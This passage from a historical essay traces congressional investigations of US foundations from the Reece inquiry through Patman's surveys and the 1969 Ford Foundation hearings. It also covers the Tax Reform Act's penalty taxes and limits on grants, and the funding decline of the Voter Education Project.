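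In January 1955 Hutchins attacked the Reece inquiry at the National Press Club in Washington, with Reece in the audience. Capital Research Center's *A Defensive, Disdainful Response to Congressional Scrutiny of Big Philanthropy*, a conservative commentary, quotes the speech at length. Hutchins called the investigation "a fraud". He accepted that the government could ask, preferably in court, whether a foundation was a tax dodge or a publicity device for its donor. But he said it could not punish a foundation for its philosophy, because a committee with the power to condemn empiricism could also condemn a college for its Presbyterianism.

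Hutchins's argument about risk was more original. He said that the grants Reece attacked had been acceptable when the foundations made them, and that nobody could expect a foundation to foresee "what would become unpopular by the time of an investigation". If foundations are judged by later opinion, obeying the law and reading the public mood won't protect them, and a careful trustee will avoid any subject on which people have strong prejudices. He closed by asking, "Who will venture now?" Hutchins was still taking such risks himself, so he was predicting how other people would behave. The incentive he described was real, but he gave no example of a grant that a foundation had abandoned.

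Later in 1955 Hutchins and his colleague W. H. Ferry announced that they were willing to hire former communists and people who had invoked the Fifth Amendment rather than testify. Within days the IRS, the House Un-American Activities Committee and a Senate subcommittee began investigating the Fund. Time reported that the head of the American Legion, the veterans' organisation, said the Fund was "giving comfort to the enemies of America".

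Henry Ford II received many angry letters. He publicly accused Hutchins and Ferry of poor judgment and privately urged Erwin Griswold, a member of the Fund's board, to lead an effort to remove them. According to Cutlip, a historian of public relations, controversy over the foundation was hurting the Ford Motor Company, so Ford had a commercial motive as well as a political one. On 19 December Griswold wrote to the other directors that Hutchins had to go.

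The board argued for thirteen hours on 7 January 1956 and kept him. It also resolved that the Fund would never employ a current or former communist, or anyone who had invoked the Fifth Amendment. A lawyer would have to clear every staff recommendation, and the directors would have to approve every award unanimously. The hiring ban was much harsher than Rusk's policy, since it excluded people for what they used to believe or for exercising a constitutional right. The unanimity rule may have mattered more for grants, because one nervous director could now block any award.

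The Fund still published a two-volume report on blacklisting in the entertainment industry that summer and in July 1957 announced studies of government secrecy and of the laws on sedition, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Fund for the Republic to Support Studies of Cold War Impact*. But Hutchins had tired of grantmaking by the spring of 1956, partly because of the time and money spent defending the Fund. He also thought its studies were a jumble and wanted scholars to discuss first principles together. In 1959 the board put the Fund's remaining money into a centre in California for such discussions.

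### Ford's half a billion dollars

On 12 December 1955, a week before Griswold's letter, the Ford Foundation announced half a billion dollars for private colleges, hospitals and medical schools. This was more than it had given away in all the years before, according to Dwight Macdonald's *Ford Foundation*. Colleges got $210 million to raise teachers' pay, hospitals $200 million and medical schools $90 million. The Harvard Crimson's *There's a Gift in Your Future* (1955) called the gift a "radical departure from past policy" and put it at about a sixth of the foundation's capital.

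These grants carried very little political risk. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, every one of the country's 615 accredited private colleges received a cheque based on its payroll, with a bonus for those that had led in raising salaries. Ford's staff did not have to judge anyone's ideas. The gift also addressed a complaint made to Reece's staff that foundations favoured Harvard, Columbia and a few others over smaller institutions. After December 1955, a congressman who attacked Ford would probably be attacking a benefactor of a college or hospital in his own district.

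That shows the gift was politically useful, but not that politics caused it. Ford also had a large financial reason to act. Nearly all the foundation's wealth was stock in one company, and the Rockefeller Archive Center connects the grants with a push to sell it. Low pay at private colleges was a real problem too. If the trustees had been swapping risky grants for safe ones, some risky programme should have shrunk to make room, but this was a one-time appropriation outside the regular programme.

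The best candidate for a programme cut under political pressure is Ford's Behavioral Sciences Division, which paid for the kind of empirical research that Reece's staff most disliked. Science for the People's *Ford Foundation and Social Control* dates the division from 1951 to 1957. But the Ford Foundation's *Annual report 1955* (1955) described a continuing interest in the field, and The Harvard Crimson's *Ford Foundation Publishes Its 56 Gifts* reported that the foundation gave Harvard $77,000 for behavioural research in 1956. The division closed three years after Reece's hearings, and a foundation responding to them would normally have acted sooner. Trustees can run a programme down slowly to avoid appearing to surrender, so the delay does not rule out a political motive, but the dates alone give little reason to believe there was one.

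### How much of this was a chill

The Fund for the Republic is the clearest case of scrutiny making a foundation more cautious. Within months of the investigations and the public outcry, its directors adopted new restrictions, including a ban on hiring people who had invoked the Fifth Amendment. Nothing suggests that they would otherwise have wanted this ban. Congress shares the responsibility with the IRS, the American Legion and Henry Ford II. The effect was only partial, since the same directors kept Hutchins and went on publishing about blacklisting.

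The effect on Kinsey's grant was weaker. Congressional pressure probably hastened a withdrawal that Gregg had proposed in 1948, and might have made it abrupt rather than gradual. The evidence that scrutiny made Ford more cautious is weak. The college and hospital grants suited a foundation under attack, but the sale of stock explains their timing at least as well, and the end of the behavioural sciences programme came too late and was too poorly explained to be strong evidence. Rockefeller did not retreat at all from its Cornell grant, though it had committed most of the money before the trouble started.

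## Wright Patman's investigations and the Ford Foundation hearings

In 1961, Wright Patman began investigating foundations' finances, which the Cox and Reece committees had mostly left to others. Patman was a populist who had spent decades attacking Wall Street, chain stores, banks and the Federal Reserve, and he saw foundations as another way for the rich to avoid taxes. In 1964 he complained that "the cream is slipping out of our tax system", leaving ordinary families to carry more of the burden on their "skim milk incomes". According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he cared much less than Cox or Reece about whether foundations were too liberal or too conservative.

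### Patman's surveys

Patman thought the IRS's files were inadequate, so he collected about ten years of financial information from more than 500 foundations himself. *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020) gives the number as 534, although one of Patman's own reports gives 543. He worked through a subcommittee of the House Small Business Committee, and he was the subcommittee's only member. His first report came out in December 1962, and by 1969 he had published more than 5,000 pages.

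One report found that 111 of the foundations each owned at least 10% of some class of a company's stock, and together they held stakes this large in 263 companies. Patman worried that this hurt small businesses. Ordinary shareholders expect dividends, but a foundation run by the family that also runs the company may not ask for any. The company can then put the money into beating its competitors.

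He also documented self-dealing, or transactions between a foundation and the people who control it. In an example Fishman gives from the period, James Rand, of the typewriter maker Remington Rand, allegedly sold his Connecticut house to his own medical research foundation for more than $230,000 and went on living there while the foundation paid his servants. The foundation also spent nearly $160,000 on a Florida laboratory that grew vegetables for Rand and his friends.

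The law did little to stop this. Since 1950 it had required insiders to deal with their foundations on terms strangers would accept, and had forbidden foundations to accumulate "unreasonable" amounts of income. Both standards were vague, and the only penalty was loss of tax exemption, which was so drastic that the IRS rarely imposed it.

Patman was better at finding scandals than at showing how common they were. Some of his facts were wrong, and he published his opinions as if they were the findings of a congressional committee. He even blamed foundations for a fall in the stock market in 1962. After the 1964 presidential election, he also examined the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, so closely that some observers thought he was trying to intimidate it, according to Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969*.

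### What the Treasury confirmed and rejected

Patman had demanded a Treasury study of foundations, but the Treasury promised one to keep the Senate Finance Committee from delaying a major tax bill. In January 1964, Treasury officials asked the committee to repeal a rule that let some very generous donors deduct all their giving and pay no income tax. Some of their examples involved gifts to foundations, and the senators were far more interested in the foundations than in the rule, so the officials offered to report on foundations within about a year.

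Thomas Troyer, a Treasury lawyer who helped draft the report and later wrote *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, recalled that an early version gave Patman generous credit. The chief of Congress's tax staff warned the drafters that the members who wrote tax law detested Patman and that the proposals would fail if they were linked to him. The drafters cut the main acknowledgement to a footnote in barely legible type. They also found much of Patman's data unreliable and surveyed about 1,300 foundations themselves, including every one with at least $10 million.

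The report, published in early 1965, confirmed much of what Patman had said about self-dealing, hoarding and business control, though only for a minority of foundations. One foundation controlled 26 companies, mostly in one city, including a newspaper, several banks, three large hotels and the state's biggest radio station. More than 70% of the businesses that were at least half owned by foundations had paid them no dividends that year, though owners with that large a stake could normally have insisted on them. These figures are hard to dismiss because they came from the foundations' own answers.

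The officials also rejected Patman's proposal to close every foundation after 25 years, because they did not think foundations had too much economic power. Their recommendations on insider deals, payouts and business holdings formed the core of the 1969 law, but the officials did not propose a tax on foundations' income or new limits on the causes foundations could support.

Patman called the report far too mild, as did Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee. Congress did nothing with it for four years. Then in January 1969 the Treasury secretary, Joseph Barr, told a committee that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no income tax, and neither had 21 with incomes above $1 million. The public demanded tax reform so strongly that the House Ways and Means Committee promptly scheduled hearings, with foundations first on the list.

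### Ford's grants

By then the Ford Foundation had given Congress other reasons to be angry. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, became its president in 1966. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of Ford's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. The center attributes the rise to pressure from Ford's staff as well as the change of leadership. Some of the money paid for voter registration in the South, whose white politicians ran many congressional committees because of their seniority.

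The registration grant that caused the most trouble was the $175,000 Ford gave the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group, in July 1967. It was for a voter registration drive and community training in Cleveland, where there had been severe riots the year before and Carl Stokes was running to become the city's first Black mayor. Capital Research Center's *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* (2021) quotes a historian's estimate that more than 25,000 people registered, nearly three-quarters of them Black. Stokes won in November by 1,851 votes.

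If that estimate is right, the city gained about ten times as many new Black voters as Stokes's margin. Not all of them will have voted, and Ford did not pay for every registration, but its money could well have decided the election. Ford may not have intended this. Bundy likened voter registration to motherhood and the Boy Scouts, saying "everyone's for it as an alternative to rocks and fire bombs". Some of his grantees had more specific aims. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organisation, spent $27,899 of a separate Ford grant on registration in Cleveland, and one of its internal memos expressed the hope of electing Stokes.

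A voter registration drive can help a candidate without mentioning them if it registers people in a neighbourhood where most will vote the same way. The choice of neighbourhood is then political, even if every form is neutral. This made the Cleveland drive a hard case under a law that banned charities from election campaigns but let them encourage people to vote.

In New York, Ford funded an experiment that gave local communities control of their schools. One of the districts, Ocean Hill-Brownsville in Brooklyn, had eight schools and a mostly Black population. Community groups there had about 20 unionised teachers removed, and the union responded in 1968 with a citywide strike. Activists distributed antisemitic pamphlets in the district, where many teachers were Jewish, and the dispute badly damaged the city's long alliance between Black and Jewish voters. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a conservative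 donors' group, calls the project "a spectacular failure" and links resentment of such grants to the regulation that followed.

Ford became warier about its New York grantees before the hearings began. In January 1969 it asked City University to review a $60,000 grant intended for a community committee whose leader, Albert Vann, was being criticized for antisemitic remarks. JTA's *Foundation Asks Restudy of Grant to Unit Headed by Vann* (1969) attributes the request to complaints from faculty members, so Congress was probably not the main cause.

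The grants that proved hardest to defend went to former members of Robert Kennedy's Senate staff and had little to do with race. After Kennedy's assassination in 1968, Ford gave the former staff members about $131,000 for travel and study. There were probably eight recipients, which works out at about $16,400 each. Fishman takes the figure of eight from a New York Times report of 13 February 1969, and the Rockefeller Archive Center gives the same number, citing Ford's own file on the awards. Capital Research Center says six in its account of Patman's testimony. Ford said in a press release that the awards gave people leaving public life up to a year of "leisure and freedom from immediate financial concerns".

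### The hearings of February 1969

The Ways and Means hearings opened on 18 February, five days after the Times story, and Patman testified first. He proposed a 20% tax on foundations' gross income, a limit of 3% on their stake in any company, and a requirement to pay out all their net income every year. Most of his statement was about money, especially families' use of foundations to keep control of companies. But he also raised the Cleveland and Kennedy grants and asked, "Are the giant foundations on the road to becoming political machines?"

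Patman singled out grants that would sound ridiculous. A foundation created by the Mellon banking family had paid for research on medieval tombstones in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and he suggested that the Mellons discuss the subject at home in Pittsburgh at their own expense. He did not mention that the same foundation had published the complete works of Carl Jung. He also pointed out that the Rockefeller Foundation had spent more than $1.6 million in India and nothing in Arkansas, the home state of the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills.

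The next day John Rooney, a Democrat from Brooklyn, told the committee that Frederick Richmond, his recent primary opponent, had given campaign speeches at churches and then presented the ministers with cheques from his own family's foundation. Rooney had won, but he warned the members that the same thing would probably happen in their districts. His account was likely to alarm them, though it did not involve the Ford Foundation.

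Bundy testified on the third day, and his statement and the questioning fill about 80 pages of the record. John Byrnes of Wisconsin, the committee's senior Republican, asked how the Kennedy awards fitted the foundation's charitable purposes. Bundy replied that they were educational. Byrnes said this stretched the word too far and that the awards looked more like severance pay. On Cleveland, Bundy said Ford had never examined how a registration drive might affect any candidate's chances. The members found this hard to believe, with good reason, since a man who had spent years in the White House would surely have known that a drive in those neighbourhoods would help Stokes.

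Martha Griffiths, a Michigan Democrat, raised the same complaint as Wormser about the Ford family's taxes and its control of the car company, and she saw no reason for the foundation to exist forever. The tax and political complaints were independent of each other, but Ford was the best-known example of both.

Bundy came across as condescending. One member, whom Fishman quotes without naming, said he had arrived "basically friendly to the foundations" and left thinking they had to be "brought down a peg". Bundy later admitted that the testimony had gone badly. He said he had been tired and that "the most important single thing to be with congressmen is good humored".

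A few days later, John D. Rockefeller III did not help the foundations' case when he defended the unlimited deduction and mentioned that he had qualified for it every year since 1961. He therefore owed no income tax, although he had voluntarily paid between 5 and 10% at a time when the top rate was 70%. Other foundation witnesses insisted that a few bad actors were responsible for the abuses and that the IRS needed only to enforce existing law more strictly, but the Treasury's survey had already made that position difficult to defend.

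The criticism continued after the foundations testified. In April Henry Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat close to Patman, told the House that Ford had funded "the architects of discord, the prophets of violence" among Mexican American groups in his state. By July Ford had backed away from funding one of them, the Mexican-American Youth Organization. The Texas Observer (1969) took this as a sign of "a new caution on the part of national foundations". The timing supports that reading for Ford, but one grant is weak evidence about other foundations. Earlier, in May, Supreme Court justice Abe Fortas resigned after the public learned that he had accepted $20,000 a year from the family foundation of a financier under criminal investigation.

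### Did Bundy cause the law?

Many people have blamed Bundy for the law that followed. Kai Bird writes in a biography that Congress "proceeded to punish Bundy", perhaps as much for his unapologetic demeanour as for his grants. According to Capital Research Center, Alan Pifer, who ran the Carnegie Corporation at the time, said years later that much of the scrutiny "really revolved around Bundy and his arrogance". Some people called the law's political restrictions the "McGeorge Bundy amendments".

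Troyer, who also testified at the hearings, thinks this view is mostly a myth. In *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* he points out that the House voted in 1950 to ban financial dealings between foundations and insiders and to tax income that foundations did not distribute, but the Senate weakened the first measure and removed the second. In 1964 Congress excluded most foundations from a more generous deduction for donors. The Treasury report followed in 1965, and over the next four years Treasury and congressional staff worked out penalties to enforce its proposals. The Ways and Means Committee warmly received the officials who had written the report, and by the end of the week Mills had strongly hinted that he agreed with their main recommendations.

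Troyer was defending his own work, so he had a reason to present the law as the product of careful study. But the votes of 1950 and 1964 are strong evidence that some financial regulation was coming whoever ran Ford. He also concedes a good deal to the other side, tracing the limits on voter registration to Cleveland, the limits on travel and study grants to the Kennedy awards, and much of the tighter accounting for grants to New York. He attributes the new tax on foundations' investment income partly to the committee's growing distrust, as one witness after another denied that anything was seriously wrong. Fishman similarly finds that most of the important changes came from the Treasury report or earlier concerns, and that the hearings' most direct result was the restrictions on political and other grants, but he thinks the law would have been milder in a calmer year.

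Ford's grants also caused hostility separately from Bundy's manner, though the popular view conflates the two. Patman had attacked the Cleveland and Kennedy grants two days before Bundy testified, and Rooney had given the members a personal reason to fear foundations' money in elections. A more modest witness might have won a lower tax or somewhat looser rules, but he would still have had to explain to Congress why a foundation had paid to register voters in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland a few months before a close election. Southern members felt threatened by the same kind of grant.

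## What the Tax Reform Act of 1969 changed

President Nixon signed the Act on 30 December 1969, after the hearings. It addressed the old complaints about foundations' money and their politics. The Act added a series of penalty taxes, each aimed at one kind of conduct, as alternatives to revoking a foundation's tax exemption. An offender pays one tax for breaking a rule and usually a second, much heavier one for failing to correct the violation. These penalties are a more credible threat than revocation because the IRS can impose them without destroying the foundation.

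In 2006 Congress doubled all the first-stage rates, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Private Foundations; and Certain Other Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2014) show.

| Rule | First tax, 1969 | First tax now | Second tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing (the insider pays) | 5% of the amount, each year | 10%, each year | 200% |
| Paying out too little | 15% of the shortfall | 30% | 100% |
| Excess business holdings | 5% of the excess | 10% | 200% |
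| Risky investments | 5% of the amount, each year | 10%, each year | 25% |
| Taxable expenditures | 10% of the amount | 20% | 100% |

If a foundation breaks these rules wilfully and repeatedly, section 507 of the tax code lets the IRS recover all the tax that it and its main donors have saved through the foundation, up to the value of its assets. Reece's Republican majority had proposed a similar penalty in 1954 for foundations that engaged in politics.

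### The financial rules

Nearly every foundation pays the tax on investment income regardless of its conduct, so the tax is not a penalty. The House voted for 7.5%, the Senate wanted far less, and they settled on 4%. A foundation earning $60 million a year therefore owed $2.4 million rather than $4.5 million. Congress cut the rate to 2% in 1978. From 1985 it offered a 1% rate to foundations that gave away a larger share of their assets than their average over the previous five years. A foundation that gave generously in a recession therefore raised its own average and found it harder to get the lower rate afterwards. Congress replaced the two rates with a single 1.39% rate in 2019, and in 2025 the House proposed a steep increase for the largest foundations.

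The Ways and Means Committee presented the tax partly as a fee for IRS supervision. The IRS audited foundations far more in the 1970s, but the tax never paid for it. Congress earmarked the revenue for supervision in 1974, but did not appropriate it for that purpose, and dropped the earmark in 1998. In *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, Troyer concludes that the tax has no rational basis. That seems right, since the committee did not ask other charities that could equally well afford it to pay a similar tax.

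The self-dealing rule targets deals like James Rand's alleged sale of his house to his own foundation. The Act bans nearly all sales, leases and loans between a foundation and its insiders at any price, so the IRS no longer has to argue about whether each price was fair. The ban is crude, since it stops a donor from selling the foundation an office at half its value, but it is much easier to enforce. Insiders may still draw reasonable pay for necessary work and lend the foundation money without interest. The ban also covers most payments to senior government officials, including federal judges, so the $20,000 a year that Justice Fortas accepted would now count as self-dealing.

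Congress added the payout rule because donors could take a deduction immediately while charities waited indefinitely for the money. Treasury officials had suggested a minimum of 3 to 3.5% of investment assets. Congress chose 6%, and required a foundation to pay out all its income if that came to more. Foundation leaders could tolerate the ban on self-dealing, but they thought the payout rule and the income tax excessive, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Inflation later strengthened their case against the payout rule, because a foundation with $100 million in bonds paying 9% had to give away all $9 million, which left nothing to protect the endowment against rising prices. Congress fixed the percentage at 5% in 1976 and dropped the income requirement in 1981.

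Because of the limits on business holdings, new foundations could no longer use the plan that *Business Week* had recommended to owners of family firms. A foundation and its insiders may together hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if outsiders control the company. Under the 20% limit, if the donor's family owns 15%, the foundation can own up to 5%. If the family owns more than 20%, the foundation can keep only up to 2%. It can't avoid this limit by holding non-voting shares like those the Ford family gave its foundation. Foundations that already owned too much of a company got ten to twenty years to reduce their stakes. A foundation that receives such a stake as a gift today gets five years, and sometimes another five. In 2006 Congress extended these limits to donor-advised funds.

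The Act also penalises investments risky enough to endanger a foundation's charitable work. The rule grew out of a minor Treasury proposal on speculation, which officials had found at only a few foundations. It exempts investments whose main purpose is charitable, such as a low-interest loan to a housing charity.

Congress also reduced the deduction donors could take for giving appreciated property to most foundations, though it later relaxed this for publicly traded shares. Troyer finds little justification for the reduction, since the other rules already dealt with every abuse Congress knew about. The Act also required foundations to publish yearly reports listing their grants, much as Cox's committee had recommended.

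### The attempt to limit foundations' lives

Senator Albert Gore Sr. pushed for Patman's proposed 25-year limit in the Finance Committee and won a compromise. After 40 years, a foundation would lose its tax exemption and its donors would lose their deductions, but it could keep operating as a taxpayer. Walter Mondale of Minnesota led the opposition on the floor, and the Senate rejected the limit 69 to 15 in December 1969.

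Troyer reads the vote as a convincing endorsement of foundations at the moment Congress was angriest with them. The margin supports him only on whether foundations should exist, since the same Congress put new limits on what they could fund.

### Taxable expenditures

Those limits are in section 4945 of the tax code, which defines five kinds of "taxable expenditure". Congress added most of them in response to grants that came up at the hearings.

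A foundation may not pay for lobbying, which includes contacting legislators and the officials who help write laws, and trying to sway public opinion about legislation. Public charities have more freedom. Since 1976 they have been able to choose a system under which they pay a 25% tax only on lobbying above an allowance, according to the U.S. Code. Congress deliberately excluded foundations from that reform. Troyer points out that the stated grounds for the 1969 ban applied equally to public charities.

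Foundations also may not spend money to influence a specific public election. They may not pay for voter registration drives either, even neutral ones, unless the group running the drive meets all these conditions:

- It is a nonpartisan 501(c)(3) organisation that works in at least five states and over more than one election period.
- It spends substantially all its income directly on its own work.
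- Apart from investment income, substantially all its support comes from exempt organisations, the public and government bodies, with no more than 25% from any one exempt organisation.
- Investment income provides no more than half its support.
- Donors to its registration drives do not restrict their gifts to particular places or to one election.

Ford's Cleveland grant would have failed the test because it paid for registration in one city a few months before one election. Even a strictly neutral group would fail if it worked only in Ohio. The rule therefore favours large national organisations over local ones, and because of the 25% limit, which the IRS applies over five years, no single foundation can sustain such a group.

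The Act also regulates grants to individuals. Before a foundation pays for anyone's travel or study, the IRS must approve its selection procedure as objective and nondiscriminatory. The grant must also be a scholarship, a prize open to the general public, or support for a specific purpose such as producing a report or improving a skill. Ford's Kennedy awards would probably have failed the selection requirement, since they went only to one senator's former staff. The same procedure applied to foundations with no interest in politics, many of which used fellowships to develop new fields.

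A foundation can give to most public charities without much formality. If it funds almost any other organisation, such as a business or a 501(c)(4) group, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility", meaning it must make reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money only on the agreed purpose, collect full reports, and pass the details to the IRS. A foundation can still support a new group that has no charitable status, but the paperwork is a reason to choose an established charity.

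The last kind of taxable expenditure is spending on anything that isn't charitable. Other charities kept some latitude to do this.

### Policy grants that stayed lawful

Section 4945 allows foundations to influence policy in several ways. They may pay for nonpartisan research and publish the results. They may give a legislative committee technical advice if it asks in writing. They may also lobby about their own existence, powers and tax exemption, so the new rules would have allowed a foundation to oppose Gore's 40-year limit.

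Treasury regulations later clarified much of what the statute had left open. A study can count as nonpartisan research even if it argues for a firm conclusion, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinions. But it may not directly urge readers to contact their representatives about a bill.

The statute was less clear about whether a foundation broke the law by supporting a public charity that did some lobbying. Regulations issued in 1990 settled most of this. A foundation may give such a charity general support if it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It may also fund a project that includes lobbying, as long as its grants do not exceed the part of the project's budget meant for other work. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on air pollution and budgets $50,000 of that for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $450,000.

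The line between general support and grants earmarked for lobbying depends more on how a grant is documented than on its effects. Money is interchangeable, so general support frees a charity's other funds for lobbying. With good legal advice, a foundation can lawfully use an unrestricted grant to support some work that would draw a penalty if the grant letter mentioned a bill.

### What a prohibited grant costs

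Suppose a foundation gives a group $200,000 to register voters who are likely to support one candidate for mayor, and the foundation's president approves the grant knowing that it is a taxable expenditure. PolicyRisk's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures* gives the current tax rates and caps, as of April 2026. The U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* (1994) gives lower rates, and its notes record no change in them since 1969.

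| Who pays, and when | 1969 rates | Current rates |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation, at first | $20,000 (10%) | $40,000 (20%) |
| President, at first | $5,000 (2.5%, equal to the cap) | $10,000 (5%, equal to the cap) |
| Foundation, if it doesn't correct the grant | $200,000 more (100%) | $200,000 more (100%) |
| President, for refusing to agree to a correction | $10,000 more (50%, capped) | $20,000 more (50%, capped) |

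At current rates, the foundation could pay $240,000 in tax on top of the grant, and the president $30,000. Without the cap, the president's second tax alone would be $100,000. The foundation can avoid its second tax by recovering as much of the money as possible and taking any other steps the IRS requires. The IRS can also waive the first tax if the foundation had reasonable cause and corrects the mistake, according to the IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes*. A foundation whose president knew the rule would struggle to show reasonable cause.

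The caps apply to each grant, however many people approve it. If ten trustees knowingly approved this grant, they would share a single first tax of $10,000, although the IRS could collect all of it from any one of them. Congress doubled the caps in 2006, but prices had risen about fivefold since 1970, so the caps were still worth much less than in 1969.

### How the rules can deter lawful grants

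Under IRS guidance, managers owe none of these taxes if they did not know the spending was taxable, or if they relied on a reasoned written legal opinion. A trustee who misjudges a hard case in good faith therefore owes nothing, even if the foundation has to pay.

The rules are more likely to deter people when they are deciding whether a grant is worth the trouble. Managers gain nothing personally by approving a controversial grant, but they may have to pay a tax themselves if the IRS decides they knew the grant broke the rules. Managers who only recommended the grant can also owe the tax, according to a separate page of IRS guidance. A legal opinion removes most of this risk, but if it costs $5,000, that is trivial for a $1 million grant and a fifth of a $25,000 one. The deterrent is probably strongest for small grants and for small foundations without staff lawyers.

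Reasonable people can disagree about when a study of a pending bill becomes an attempt to pass it, or whether the study's account of the facts is full and fair. The IRS's technical guide to taxable expenditures, published in 2022, runs to 129 pages and isn't binding, according to Freeman Law. This uncertainty may lead a cautious board to avoid funding research on any pending bill, even though the law allows it.

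However, detailed rules can reassure foundations. A lawyer can tell a foundation that a grant fits the 1990 regulations, but can't be as certain under the "no substantial part" test for public charities. A foundation that makes one mistake now usually risks a 20% tax rather than losing its exemption. F. Emerson Andrews, a leading authority on foundations, called the Act "severely punitive", but McGeorge Bundy urged foundations to help make the new rules "permanent safeguards against abuse". IRS audits in the 1970s and 1980s consistently found that foundations were complying. They may have learned where the limits were, or many may have stayed well within them.

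## Did foundations become more cautious after 1969?

IRS auditors could check whether foundations obeyed the new law, but not whether they had also given up grants that the law allowed. Voter registration is a good place to look for lost grants, because Congress set detailed conditions for funding it and one large organisation, the Voter Education Project (VEP), depended on foundations to pay for it. The VEP financed drives to register Black voters across the South. Its income collapsed in the mid-1970s, and it closed in 1992.

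### The Voter Education Project before the Act

Civil rights leaders, foundation officials and members of the Kennedy administration planned the Voter Education Project (VEP) in private meetings between July 1961 and March 1962, as Faulkenbury recounts in *Poll Power, Money Power* (2019). The VEP was part of the Southern Regional Council, an Atlanta research group that worked to improve race relations. It gave small grants to other groups, which ran the voter registration drives. John Lewis, who later directed the VEP, said a grant might be a hundred dollars a week for six weeks. The founders needed the IRS to agree that this work was not partisan politics, and the IRS agreed in March 1962 after the Justice Department urged it to.

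Cutler's *Planting Seeds* (1984) puts the VEP's first-year income at $265,673, mostly from the Taconic and Field foundations and the Edgar Stern Family Fund. Few other foundations were interested in such work. Dobson's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2014) describes only a handful that supported the movement's leading organisations, and their support was modest.

Seven years before the Act, these funders were already careful enough to disguise their grants, which is a mild form of retreat. The VEP kept their names out of its press releases so that southern conservatives would not learn that northern foundations were paying to register Black voters.

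Between April 1962 and November 1964, about 688,000 more Black southerners registered to vote. Groups with grants from the Voter Education Project (VEP) registered 327,588 of them. The VEP spent about $856,000 on 129 projects in those years, according to the history blog Process, or roughly $2.60 for each voter its grantees registered. Its grantees registered far fewer voters per dollar in Mississippi, where white resistance was fiercest, and the VEP stopped funding drives there in late 1963.

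Vernon Jordan, an Atlanta lawyer, ran a second, larger phase from 1966. Cutler credits him with more than 600 projects in four years, though Jordan told a Senate subcommittee there had been nearly 500. More than a million Black southerners registered between 1965 and 1969. In his testimony, in History Matters' *A Clear Signal to Officials of the White South*, Jordan attributed this partly to the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which had banned literacy tests in much of the region.

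### What the 1969 rules did to it

The House's tax-writing committee first considered banning foundations from voter registration altogether. It relented, and its report named the Southern Regional Council as a group that foundations could continue to support. In *What Does Tax Policy Have to Do with the Civil Rights Movement?* (2019), Faulkenbury blames the harshest conditions in the final law mainly on two southern senators, Russell Long and Herman Talmadge. He argues that both men knew how much the Voter Education Project (VEP) had changed the southern electorate and used tax reform as cover to attack the project.

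He thinks the five-state minimum and the 25% limit on support from any one foundation "wrecked the VEP's strategy and operations." The five-state minimum can't have been much of an obstacle for the VEP, which already worked in eleven states. It did more harm to local groups, which could no longer get foundation money for registration directly and, if anything, had more reason to apply to the VEP.

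The 25% limit was much more serious, since three foundations had provided most of the VEP's first-year income. Suppose four foundations each give a group $100,000 and it has no other income. Each provides 25%, so the group qualifies. If one drops out, the other three each provide a third, and the group must raise $100,000 from other donors to bring them back within the limit. The five-year averaging allows some time for this, but a group with few willing funders could lose its eligibility for all foundation support because one of them left.

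To meet the new rule, the VEP separated from the Southern Regional Council. It became independent in June 1971, according to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Voter Education Project*, and then had to get its own tax exemption and raise its own money.

Lewis, who had succeeded Jordan in 1970, looked for donors outside the foundations. AUC Woodruff Library's *The Promotional Campaign; Fancy Friends and Glowing Endorsements* describes a mailing that carried endorsements from five public figures and was meant partly to show that the VEP was nonpartisan. Only one of the five was a Republican, the liberal Senator Jacob Javits. Lewis also toured the South with Julian Bond, a Georgia state legislator, to register voters and ask for donations. On their first tour in 1971, they made 39 stops in Mississippi, and the VEP began registering Mexican Americans in Texas the same year. Its field work was therefore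 expanding more than a year after the Act became law.

### Why its income fell

Cutler's figures show what happened to the VEP's money.

| Year | Income or budget | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| First year (1962–63) | $265,673 | Three foundations gave most of it |
| 1972 | $708,331 | Presidential election; third year under the Act |
| 1973 | $478,873 | No national election |
| 1975 | $206,487 | No national election; recession |
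| 1982 | $244,000 | New director |
| 1983 | $450,000 | Ford had renewed its support |

In 1972 the VEP had about twice as much money as it had spent in an average year between 1962 and 1964, which suggests that the Act did not cut off its funding at once. Its income then fell by 71% in three years. Part of that drop reflects the electoral calendar, since foundations gave more in national election years. But income also fell by 57% between 1973 and 1975, neither of which was a national election year. In 1974 the VEP cut its staff from 21 to nine.

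The rules did not change between 1973 and 1975, but share prices nearly halved from the start of 1973 to late 1974, which shrank foundations' endowments. The New Georgia Encyclopedia attributes the VEP's cuts to the recession and does not mention any new caution among the VEP's funders. Faulkenbury, however, writes that foundations became "much more cautious" with the VEP after the Act.

The abstract of the dissertation *Poll Power* (2016) dates the VEP's struggles from Lewis's resignation in 1976. Lewis had a long record with foundation staff, so losing him must have hurt the VEP, but most of the fall in income came while he was still director. His departure better explains why the VEP did not recover quickly than why its income fell. His successor resigned because of illness at the end of 1978, and when Geraldine Thompson took over in 1981, she found $111.76 in the bank.

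Interest had also faded. Thompson recalled that people "believed black people had it made". They were wrong about registration. According to Jordan's testimony, 59.5% of Black adults were registered in the southern states covered by the Voting Rights Act, compared with 83.8% of white adults. But the belief was common, and a funder who held it could have left the VEP for that reason rather than out of fear.

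The VEP recovered somewhat under the same tax rules. Ford renewed its funding, which according to Thompson "set the tone for others", and the VEP paid for 92 projects in 1983, compared with well over a hundred a year under Jordan. Prices had more than doubled since 1972, and the 1983 budget was worth less than a third of the 1972 budget.

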